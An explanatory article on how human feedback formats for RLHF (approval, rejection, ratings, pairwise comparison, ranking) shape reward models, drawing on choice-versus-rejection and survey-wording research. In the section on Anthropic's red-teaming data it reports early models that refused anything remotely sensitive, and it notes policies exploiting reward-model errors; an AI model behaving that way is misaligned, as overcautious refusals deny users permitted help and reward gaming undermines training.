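# How approving, rejecting, rating and ranking yield different human feedback for training AI

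## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer or a tactful email. Even without a formula, most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, traces its origins to economics, philosophy and control engineering. The ideas from economics include the assumption that people have settled preferences, which their choices reveal.

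Verdicts come from labelers, whom developers recruit to judge outputs, and from users who volunteer feedback with a click. Either group may approve an output, reject it, rate it on a scale, compare it with another or rank it among several. Endorsing an output means approving it or picking it out, and rejecting one means disapproving of it or ruling it out. Developers often treat all of these answers as interchangeable measures of the same preference. Whether that is safe depends partly on how people answer and partly on what happens to their verdicts afterward.

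### From a verdict to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Reply A, from OpenAI's GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. Reply B, from Google's smaller Flan-T5-XXL, is "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The person judging preferred A.

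*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the classic pipeline for using such a verdict, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the labeling. They first wrote good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3, which had previously learned only to predict text, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

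Labelers then ranked several machine-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers used these rankings to fit a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. For the question about South Africa, the record would contain the prompt, the chosen answer A and the rejected answer B, but not the reason for the choice. Fitting raises A's score relative to B's. A is correct, but it is also longer, politer and more cautious than B, so the reward model can learn which of those qualities led to the choice only from a great many other pairs.

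In the last stage no person judges anything. The language model writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For each answer, the quantity to maximize is

score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The second term penalizes the language model for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the language model could learn to produce odd text that is unlike the reward model's training data but happens to score highly. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the scores, but it doesn't correct them.

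*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. Training fits these scores to the labelers' choices with the same loss a reward model would use, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

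By 2026 people supply only some of the judgments. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert dates the change to the arrival of models at GPT-4's level, before which AI-generated data was too unreliable for this stage of training. The cost of human comparisons also contributed. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook's online edition, Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over perhaps six weeks. AI judges now make many of the comparisons, sometimes by applying written principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. For mathematics, code and instructions with a checkable condition, such as starting each sentence with the letter g, a program can test the answer without relying on anyone's opinion.

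Human judgment is still used mostly where no such test exists. Professional workforces produce preference data for the most popular models, chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices from their users, and Arena, a public site, compares models using its visitors' votes. The exact balance between human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is not public.

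### The same two answers in five formats

Labelers could have judged the two replies about South Africa in any of the following ways. The verdicts are invented, but plausible.

| Format | What the labeler answers | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | "Is this a good answer?", for each reply | A: yes. B: no. |
| Rejection | "Is this a bad answer?", for each reply | A: no. B: yes. |
| Rating | Quality from 1 to 7, for each reply | A: 6. B: 2. |
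| Pairwise comparison | "Which is better?" or "Which is worse?" | A over B |
| Ranking | The order of A, B and two more replies: C, which gives only Ramaphosa's name, and D, which declines to answer | C, A, D, B |

The formats record different information, even though every record in the table puts A ahead of B. An approval shows that an answer met the labeler's own quality threshold, but a labeler who approves both replies leaves no order between them. A comparison gives an order but no level of quality. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer may only be the less wrong of two wrong ones. A rating gives both if people use the scale in the same way, but often they do not. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, lists a pull toward the middle of the scale and effects of presentation order among the systematic biases of ratings. Rankings give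 many pairwise comparisons per task (four answers contain six pairs, nine contain 36) but require more work from the labeler as the list grows.

Mixed forms are common too. A labeler may mark how much better A is than B, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties.

Most of this detail disappears before training. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs. Developers who use UltraFeedback, a large collection of ratings by an AI judge, pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Anthropic's researchers let workers say how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped comparisons marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

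Even the yes-or-no boxes on a labeling form can mix endorsement with rejection. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether an answer "fails to follow the correct instruction", which is a fault, and whether it satisfies a constraint in the instruction, which is a merit. Anyone who compares the two boxes has to assume that leaving "fails" blank is equivalent to ticking a box marked "follows".

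### The Bradley-Terry model

A pair of answers turns into scores through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on nothing except the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that labelers will prefer A 73% of the time.

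Fitting works by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the scores by a larger amount in the opposite direction. Over many judgments of the same pair, these adjustments balance when the predicted share of labelers choosing A equals the observed share. If 80 out of 100 labelers choose A, the balance occurs at a score gap of log(80/20), or about 1.39; if 70 do, it occurs at about 0.85. A real reward model is seldom trained on a hundred judgments of the same pair and has to pool similar pairs, but the score gap still essentially reflects how often people picked one side.

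Adding 5 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note, and no particular score marks the point where answers become acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero themselves, at the average score of the labelers' own written answers. When people approve an answer, they are judging that it has reached the point of being acceptable, which comparisons leave undefined.

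The formula is also symmetrical. Because σ(−z) equals 1 − σ(z), a 73% chance that a labeler calls A the better answer is also a 73% chance that the labeler calls B the worse one. The formula has no term for whether the labeler was asked to pick the better answer or the worse one.

Bai and colleagues relied on this symmetry with real data. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better of two answers. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. The base dataset held 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmfulness. To train for harmlessness, the researchers reversed the harmfulness choices, treating the answer the worker passed over as the preferred one. This did not test whether the reversal is valid, because the two tasks asked about different qualities and red-teamers also steered their conversations toward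 harm. Bai and colleagues thought the steering had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have users mostly pick the more beneficial answer.

They also checked whether score gaps predicted choices at the rate the formula gives. The fit was very good for a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, while a model trained on the mixture was slightly under-confident. This supports the formula for the questions the workers were asked, but it doesn't show whether other questions would have drawn different answers.

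### When two questions ought to agree

Reading "worse" as "better" in reverse assumes complementarity, meaning that rejecting an option is the exact opposite of endorsing it, so either question gives the same information. The psychologists Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, use a test for pairs in which one group says which option it would choose and another says which it would reject. If complementarity holds, the share choosing A and the share rejecting A add up to 100%. For longer lists, complementarity means that including the suitable options and striking out the unsuitable ones should leave the same set. Yaniv and Schul (2000), in *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice*, point out that this follows from three standard assumptions of decision theory.

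Procedure invariance is the broader assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. In *Selection Versus Rejection*, Chen calls it basic to rational theories of choice. RLHF needs a similar assumption because a reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of how people were asked to judge it. The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions. For example, the person must be able to compare any two options, and their preferences must not be circular. *Lecture 8* of the textbook's course concedes that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context and framing.

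Asking labelers whether they approve an answer can give a different result from asking whether they reject it. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers approve answer A, while 25 of another 100, drawn at random from the same pool, reject it. Then 75% of the second group declined to reject the answer, but only 60% of the first group approved it. This 15-point gap is an asymmetry between approving and rejecting, provided it is larger than chance would produce between two random groups. The asymmetry can also affect how answers rank, so that A comes out ahead of B under one question and behind it under the other.

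Approvals and comparisons can rank the same two answers differently even when every labeler is consistent. Suppose 60 labelers find both A and B acceptable but slightly prefer B, and 40 accept only A. A wins on approvals, 100 to 60, but B wins the comparison, 60 to 40. With a group like this, a developer who swaps one method for the other reverses the training signal.

### Random error and systematic shift

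People disagree about outputs whatever the feedback format. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and when Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of their crowdworkers' comparisons, the two groups agreed on about 63%. Some of this disagreement comes from real differences in taste, and some from random errors, such as a misread line or a slip of the mouse, which push some verdicts one way and some the other.

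Collecting more judgments reduces random error but not systematic error. If 70% of a population prefers A, a sample of 100 labelers will typically miss that figure by four or five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. But if the wording of the question lowers the share choosing A by eight points, 10,000 labelers will give a figure very close to 62%, and collecting more judgments will only make that wrong figure look more certain. In a Bradley-Terry model, the score gap would settle near 0.49 instead of the correct 0.85.

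In two-way choices, however, labelers who click at random pull every share toward one half. If one in five does so, a true 80% becomes 74%. This narrows the score gap without reversing the order. Complementarity still holds as long as equally many labelers click at random under both questions.

Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias. An asymmetry between formats would be a bias, and researchers could not detect it in a dataset built from a single question, however large. Collecting feedback is a form of survey research, and survey researchers look for this kind of bias with a split ballot, an experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of the same question.

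## Picking the better option versus rejecting the worse one

In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir described eight problems in which complementarity failed, although it seems almost too obvious to test when there are only two options.

Most of the problems paired what Shafir called an impoverished option, which had unremarkable features, with an enriched option, which had some very good features and some bad ones. In the best-known problem, participants imagined serving on a jury deciding sole custody of a child after a messy divorce. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems, lots of work-related travel and an extremely active social life.

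Some participants decided which parent to award custody to, and 64% of them picked parent B. Others decided which parent to deny custody to, and 55% of them picked parent B. The two shares total 119%, instead of the 100% that complementarity requires. In the other problems, which involved vacations, university courses, lotteries, ice cream and political candidates, the enriched option's shares totaled between 110% and 125%.

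### Two explanations

Shafir's explanation was compatibility: good features weigh more when people are choosing, because they look for reasons to choose, and bad features weigh more when they are rejecting, because they look for reasons to reject. An enriched option has many good and bad features, so it gives people many reasons to do either.

Suppose the enriched option has 3 units of good and 3 of bad, and the bland option has 1 of each. Suppose also that people weight good by 1.2 and bad by 0.8 when choosing an option, and swap those weights when rejecting one.

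choosing: enriched = 1.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = 1.2; bland = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

rejecting: enriched = 0.8 × 3 − 1.2 × 3 = −1.2; bland = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4

The enriched option scores 0.8 higher than the other option when people choose and 0.8 lower when they reject. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means people choose the enriched option 69% of the time and also reject it 69% of the time. If a developer counted each rejection as a choice of the other option and mixed the rejections with an equal number of choices, the two options would split evenly. A reward model fitted to this mixture would score them equally, although neither group was indifferent.

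In 1997 the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed a rival explanation called accentuation. He suggested that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so every difference between the options, good or bad, counts for more when they choose. The option that is more attractive overall would then win by a larger margin when people choose than when they reject, whether or not it is the mixed one.

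The two accounts make the same prediction when the enriched option is more attractive than the bland one, and different predictions when it is less attractive. The table keeps the bland option at 1 and 1 and varies the enriched one. For accentuation, it multiplies the plain difference between the options by 1.2 when people choose and by 0.8 when they reject.

| Enriched option | Compatibility: chosen + rejected | Accentuation: chosen + rejected |
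|---|---|---|
| 4 good, 3 bad | 88% + 50% = 138% | 77% + 31% = 108% |
| 3 good, 3 bad | 69% + 69% = 138% | 50% + 50% = 100% |
| 3 good, 4 bad | 50% + 88% = 138% | 23% + 69% = 92% |

A sum above 100% for an unattractive enriched option is therefore evidence for compatibility, and a sum below 100% is evidence for accentuation.

Accentuation may occur without any need for justification. Chen and Proctor (2017), in *Role of accentuation in the selection/rejection task framing effect*, compared the two accounts online and with eye tracking. They suggested that rejecting is the harder task, which leaves people less attention for telling the options apart and makes their answers noisier. Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, shows that such noise is enough to break complementarity. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and all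 of them choose it. If errors lower A's support to 70% when people reject, then 30% reject A, and the shares choosing and rejecting A add up to 110% rather than 100%.

### The replication dispute

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 psychological findings, gave the custody problem to 7,901 people. Participants chose parent B 45.5% of the time when asked to award custody and 47.6% of the time when asked to deny it. These rates sum to 93%, and the effect was small and in the opposite direction from Shafir's (d = −0.13, in standard deviations).

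Shafir objected that the project had not varied the order in which the parents appeared. If parent B always came second, order alone could explain the shortfall. For example, if 7% of participants picked the first parent regardless of the question and everyone else answered consistently, B's two shares would add up to 93%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a seven-point gap.

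Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, dealt with that objection and repeated all eight problems. They recruited 1,026 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whereas Shafir had tested students with pencil and paper. The effect replicated in two problems, both choices between two lotteries. Four problems showed no clear effect, and two showed an effect in the opposite direction. The average effect across all eight was d = −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), compared with 0.32 in the original data.

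The table shows the enriched option's shares in the seven two-option problems. The eighth problem had three lotteries and a two-step rejection, so its percentages are not directly comparable.

| Problem | 1993: chosen + rejected | 2021: chosen + rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Child custody | 64% + 55% = 119% | 54.3% + 47.5% = 101.8% |
| Vacation spot | 67% + 48% = 115% | 44.4% + 51.4% = 95.8% |
| University course | 75% + 35% = 110% | 54.5% + 40.6% = 95.1% |
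| Lottery, first pair | 75% + 50% = 125% | 81.7% + 31.3% = 113.0% |
| Lottery, second pair | 77% + 40% = 117% | 85.2% + 33.4% = 118.6% |
| Ice cream flavor | 72% + 45% = 117% | 56.4% + 46.9% = 103.3% |
| Political candidate | 21% + 92% = 113% | 9.3% + 70.9% = 80.2% |

The sums in the 2021 column range from 80% to 119%. Their deviations from 100% cancel out in the average, so an average effect of zero does not support complementarity, which would require every sum to be close to 100%.

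The departures also follow the pattern that accentuation predicts. The sums are well above 100% for the enriched lotteries, which were popular, and well below 100% for the enriched candidate, who was very unpopular. Across 7,182 decisions, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that the more popular an enriched option was overall, the more its share rose when people chose instead of rejecting. They got the same result when they replaced popularity with each participant's own ratings of the options. The noise explanation also fits, because in six of the seven problems, people who were rejecting split more evenly between the options than people who were choosing.

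After each decision, participants rated both options on a scale from very bad to very good. The enriched option's ratings hardly depended on whether the participant had been choosing or rejecting; the largest difference was 0.09 standard deviations. So whether people were asked to choose or reject seems to have affected their decisions more than their opinions of the options.

Shafir and Cheek replied that participants in 2021 had effectively faced different problems from those of 1993, because the features had changed in meaning. They had people rate parental features from −5 to 5. Average working hours, which Shafir had treated as neutral, now scored about 2, and a relatively stable social life had also become clearly positive, so Parent A was no longer bland. Opinion could shift even faster, as people rated frequent work travel as neutral in 2017 and as negative in 2022.

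Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the custody problem, using features that had the intended ratings. In one, 71% of participants awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it, for a total of 128%. The other version was closer to the original wording, and its total was 119%, the same as in 1993. Shafir and Cheek preregistered the experiments, which had 552 and 564 participants.

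In their rejoinder, *On the process and value of direct close replications*, Chandrashekar and Feldman (2025) defended repeating original materials and asked for full transparency about what the theory assumes and how to test it. The 1993 article had not told anyone to rate the features first. Shafir and Cheek published an update of only one of the eight problems, without registering in advance how close to zero a neutral feature had to be. The 1993 ratings no longer exist, so nobody can measure how much people's views of the features have changed. If researchers can blame any failed replication on outdated materials, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

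These are good objections to the claim that changed meanings explain all the failures, but they don't account for the new results, which came from preregistered experiments with more than three times the original sample.

Ganzach reviewed the studies that used Shafir's design and concluded that accentuation can explain all of them and that none favors compatibility over accentuation. One of Shafir's own problems is an exception. Of the seven two-option problems, this one best separates the theories. In 1993 only 21% of participants voted for the enriched candidate, so accentuation predicts a sum below 100%, but the sum was 113%, which favors compatibility. In 2021 the same problem gave 80%, which favors accentuation.

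Accentuation alone also has trouble explaining the results of the updated custody problem. Paying less attention to differences can shrink a majority toward 50%, but it shouldn't turn a majority into a minority. Yet most people who were choosing a parent chose the enriched one, and most people who were rejecting a parent rejected that same one. The second majority, 57% of roughly 275 people, is a little over two standard errors above one half, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. Accentuation could also produce the reversal if the enriched parent's opponents felt much more strongly than that parent's supporters. Ganzach asks for a preregistered experiment in which the bland options are the more attractive ones, which would be more informative than repeating the old problems.

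Shafir's general rule that enriched options get more than their share under both questions has not held up. But in both the 2021 and 2024 experiments, choosing and rejecting were not always complementary, with departures of 13 to 28 percentage points. The two camps disagree mainly about when and why these departures occur. For many pairs, including half of the problems in 2021, the difference was too small to detect.

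When training a reward model, the cause of the difference between choosing and rejecting matters as much as its size. If rejecting is only noisier, treating the option people didn't reject as the preferred one gives the right order, but the score gaps are too small. In the second lottery problem of 2021, choices imply a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.75 in favor of the enriched lottery, and rejections imply a gap of 0.69. If compatibility is at work, the order can change. In the updated custody problem, choices imply a gap of 0.90 in favor of the enriched parent, and rejections imply a gap of 0.28 against that parent.

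### Asking labelers for the more harmful answer

Developers who collect comparisons of AI answers usually ask only for the better one. The annotator guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) offer two choices, "A is Better" and "B is Better". *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a five-point scale on which either answer can be "slightly better" or "much better". Cohere's annotators first score each answer from flawed to perfect, and they can mark common failures, so they may already be thinking about faults when they are asked which answer is better.

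Anthropic's red-teaming data, for which Bai and colleagues had workers pick the more harmful answer, is an important exception. The interface was otherwise nearly the same as for helpfulness. Reversing each pick gives the training loss

loss = −log σ(r(answer not picked) − r(answer picked as more harmful))

Someone who downloads the data may not notice the reversal. Hugging Face's *HH-RLHF-Harmless-Base Dataset*, a version formatted for a training software library, has one column called "chosen" and another called "rejected". It describes the chosen answer as a "response deemed harmless by human evaluators." But the workers had only judged the other answer to be more harmful, so both could have been very harmful.

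The red-teamers may have been choosing rather than rejecting. Their job was to provoke bad behavior, so a more harmful answer was a success, and the conversation continued from it. Bai and colleagues later tried having red-teamers pick the least harmful answer, but some workers found this confusing while also trying to provoke harm, and the confusion often led to errors in the data. This is direct evidence from AI feedback that a question can produce errors when it conflicts with the labeler's goal. However, Bai and colleagues give no error rate, and a conflict of goals is different from the asymmetry that Shafir studied.

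Early models trained on the harmfulness data gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the conversations that the workers' picks produced. Each pick of the more harmful answer made the conversation worse, so beyond the first turn the data contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. A model could score well with replies like "I can't answer that." It had little chance to learn what the researchers called hostage negotiation, where the model explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. This could happen even with perfectly consistent labelers, because the problem is which answers they were given to compare.

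Compatibility, if it applies to such judgments, would push in the same direction. For example, a user might ask how to get into a neighbor's locked shed. One reply flatly refuses. The other explains the legal trouble, suggests talking to the neighbor and mentions in passing that cheap padlocks are easy to force. A labeler looking for merits might prefer the longer reply, but a labeler looking for harm would pick it as the worse one. If that rejection is then recorded as a preference for the other reply, the training data would favor the refusal.

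A consistent labeler could pick the same reply as both the more helpful and the more harmful one. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other.

Questions worded as opposites don't always get opposite answers. Shafir and Cheek recall a 1999 experiment in which American participants compared Ronald Reagan with John Major, the former British prime minister, whom they knew less about. Reagan was picked by 61% of those asked who was more confident, and by 71% of those asked who was more insecure. The explanation was that the more people know about a person, the more easily they can think of something that fits either word. A long, detailed AI answer might have a similar effect, because it gives a labeler more material in which to find whatever quality the question mentions. This extrapolates from judgments of politicians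 to judgments of text, so it would need its own test.

The quality of the pair may also matter. *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject* describes experiments in which the usual differences between selecting and rejecting reversed when both options were bad. People gave more weight to the differences between options when selecting among good ones or rejecting among bad ones. If labelers behave the same way, asking "which is worse?" could separate two harmful answers more clearly, while "which is better?" could work better for two good ones. Using one wording for every pair would then make the labels noisier for part of the dataset.

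Labelers in particular may give noisy feedback. Ganzach suggests that Mechanical Turk workers put less effort into the harder task of rejecting than Shafir's Princeton students did, which would explain why accentuation dominated in 2021. About 80% of the data Bai and colleagues collected came from Mechanical Turk, but they selected workers who wrote well, so their group was probably more careful than average.

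No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned labelers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?" for the same pairs of AI answers. The closest is a small survey of how framing changes scores, reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Fifteen participants rated AI responses for preference and two pairs of reworded prompts for harm, on scales from 1 to 100. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between the two wordings of a prompt, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. Yet only two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more on prompts with the same meaning, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The survey didn't compare endorsing with rejecting, and it had too few people and prompts to give a usable estimate of the effect of wording, though it suggests that the effect is worth studying.

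The missing experiment would not be expensive. With about 400 labelers per question, each judging one pair, a developer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a sum ten points away from 100%. Best-worst scaling, in which people name both the best and the worst item in a set, already collects both kinds of judgment, though from the same person. Choosing the pairs would be harder. An experiment that averaged over all sorts of answers could repeat the 2021 result, in which large effects in opposite directions left an overall effect near zero. The experiment would need to separate good pairs from bad ones and include some pairs in which the bland answer is the more attractive one.

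## Yes-or-no verdicts on a single answer

A labeler who sees one answer at a time must decide whether it is good enough without comparing it to others. The developer can ask "Should this be approved?" or "Should this be rejected?" If the two questions are complementary, the share of labelers who approve an answer will equal the share who decline to reject it. Pollsters have tested a close equivalent of this prediction since the 1940s.

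In 1941 Donald Rugg reported a split ballot on free speech, with about 1,300 Americans in each half. In one half, 75% said no when asked whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, but in the other half only 54% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2007), in *Hoe makkelijk is een niet moeilijke tekst?* ("How easy is a not difficult text?"), point out that about three quarters should have said yes to forbidding. The 25% who would allow the speeches and the 54% who would forbid them add up to 79%, so many people must have been ready to say no to both questions.

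Later polls gave mixed results. In a 1989 US survey described in Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?*, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, but 32% said it should not allow them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were nearly equal, at 34% and 35%. The effect can also reverse. In a 1988 experiment on smoking in public places, Germans who filled in a written questionnaire showed the same asymmetry as Rugg's respondents, while Americans said yes to forbidding more often than no to allowing. Neither country showed a significant effect when interviewers asked the questions aloud.

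The Dutch linguist Bregje Holleman pooled the forbid/allow experiments since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999). Across 52 questions, "no, don't forbid" was on average 14.2 percentage points more common than "yes, allow". The gap varied so much between questions that the average is a poor guide to any single one.

### The same opinion, a different answer

The wording might change what people think about the speeches, or only how they turn their opinion into a yes or a no. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested this with questions about environmental issues and ethnic groups. If "forbid" and "allow" brought out different attitudes, people's answers to one forbid question would predict their answers to another forbid question better than their answers to an allow question. After correcting for random error, Holleman found that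 the correlation between a forbid question and an allow question was the same as between two questions with the same verb. The wording therefore seems to change only how people turn their opinion into a yes or a no.

Timing data also support this. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, measured reaction times on medical and ethical questions. People took equally long to read both versions of a question but longer to choose an answer when the question said "forbid".

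In that experiment the question and the answer options appeared separately, so people couldn't look back and forth between them as they normally would. In *Agree or Disagree?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011) removed this restriction and tracked the eyes of 28 people, nearly all of them students, as they filled in a web survey about smoking policy. The first reading took the same time for positive and negative questions, but people went back to reread the negative ones more often. Later eye tracking found slightly slower first readings of negative words such as "bad", but the larger differences still came after the first reading.

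The usual explanation for the difference in mapping is that "yes, forbid" sounds harsh and "yes, allow" sounds like encouragement, so people with moderate opinions avoid both. Holleman tested this in ten experiments, reported in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), and found that it explains only part of the asymmetry. She also found that answers to "allow" questions have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. A person who says no to allowing something may want a ban, or may just not want to give it official approval.

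### Two thresholds

A simple model shows how one opinion can produce both answers. Let r be an answer's quality as labelers see it, t the threshold it must reach before they approve it, and u the threshold it must fall below before they reject it. Then

P(approve) = σ(r − t)

P(reject) = σ(u − r)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Here it allows for slips and changes of mood, and for the fact that some labelers are stricter than others. The share who decline to reject is 1 − σ(u − r), which equals σ(r − u). This matches the share who approve only if t and u are the same.

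Suppose r is 0.5, t is 1 and u is 0. The chance of approval and the chance of rejection are then both σ(−0.5), or 38%, so 62% of labelers decline to approve the answer and 62% decline to reject it. A developer who asked about approval would conclude that most labelers disliked the answer, while one who asked about rejection would conclude that most accepted it. The labelers have the same opinion in both cases, which is that the answer is too weak to approve but too good to reject.

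The percentages from a split ballot are enough to calculate the distance between the thresholds. For Rugg's question it is log(75/25) − log(54/46), or 0.94, which is almost the same as in the example.

With that distance fixed at 1, the asymmetry depends heavily on how good the answer is:

| Quality of the answer (r) | Approve | Decline to reject | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (poor) | 3% | 8% | 5 points |
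| 0.5 (middling) | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 3.5 (good) | 92% | 97% | 5 points |

A developer who tested both wordings on obviously good and obviously bad answers could easily conclude that the wording hardly matters. The pattern may also explain some of the variation between Holleman's 52 questions, since opinion was more one-sided on some issues than others. It can't explain reversals like the one among American respondents on smoking. Such reversals require u to be higher than t, so that some people would say yes to both questions.

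Chessa and Holleman found direct support for a difference in thresholds. They built a mathematical model of how people retrieve an attitude and turn it into a response, fitted it to answers to "allow" questions and used it to predict answers to "forbid" questions. The version that worked had a higher threshold for saying yes to "forbid", and it predicted both answers and reaction times. In the notation above, this means a lower u, because quality must fall further before people reject. The size of the shift depended on both the person and the issue.

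It is less clear who falls between the thresholds. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) describes the evidence on strength of opinion as very mixed. In one earlier experiment, the asymmetry disappeared when researchers left out respondents who called themselves indifferent, which suggests that people with no strong view fall there. But other researchers found larger wording effects among people with more intense attitudes, and Holleman found no relation with several measures of attitude strength.

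A single rejection doesn't show whether the answer was poor or the labeler was strict, but a developer with a long record of that labeler's verdicts can estimate their threshold for approval.

### Telling good from bad versus being ready to say yes

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate skill from strictness. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to study how well people pick out faint signals, such as blips on a radar screen. It describes a judge with two numbers:

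d′ = z(share of good answers accepted) − z(share of bad answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of good answers accepted) + z(share of bad answers accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling good answers from bad ones. A higher c means the judge is less willing to accept any answer, good or bad. This simple version of the theory assumes that judges' impressions vary as much for good answers as for bad ones.

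A developer could ask two groups of labelers to judge computer programs that automatic tests have already sorted into working and broken. One group decides whether to approve each program. The other decides whether to reject it, and the developer counts any program this group doesn't reject as accepted.

| Question | Working programs accepted | Broken programs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
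| "Should this be approved?" | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "Should this be rejected?" | 93% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.75 |

The groups are equally skilled. If half the programs work, each group judges about 72% of them correctly, but the people approving turn away half the working programs, while the people rejecting let through half the broken ones. If the developer pooled the verdicts without recording which question each person answered, a working program from the approval group would have the same 50% acceptance rate as a broken program from the rejection group.

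Rejecting could also be harder than approving, which is how the accentuation account explains choices between two options. If so, d′ would be lower for the rejection question, and the verdicts would contain less information as well as reflecting a different cutoff. Holleman's correlations suggest that "forbid" and "allow" questions differ mainly in c. Answers to "allow" questions have a less definite meaning, which probably lowers d′ a little too, but for the approval question rather than the rejection question.

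Calculating d′ requires an answer key. Matters of taste have none, so researchers have to use methods like Holleman's, which check whether two questions rank people or items the same way.

### Acquiescence

In Rugg's experiment, people leaned toward no under both wordings. Survey researchers more often worry about acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of content. More than a hundred studies have found it in at least some respondents.

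A large set of surveys in the United States and China covered 53 political claims and facts. Each respondent saw either a statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation. For all but one of the 53, more people endorsed the original claim when that meant saying yes to it than when it meant saying no to its negation. In an extreme case, 64% agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, but only 22% disagreed with the statement that he hadn't.

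Researchers have proposed three main causes of acquiescence. Some people may be agreeable by temperament or find it polite to say yes, an idea that one researcher tested in Kazakhstan because of its culture of politeness. Others may defer to an interviewer of higher status. Still others may say yes by default to save effort when they don't know or don't care. For decades the standard finding was that people with less education acquiesce most.

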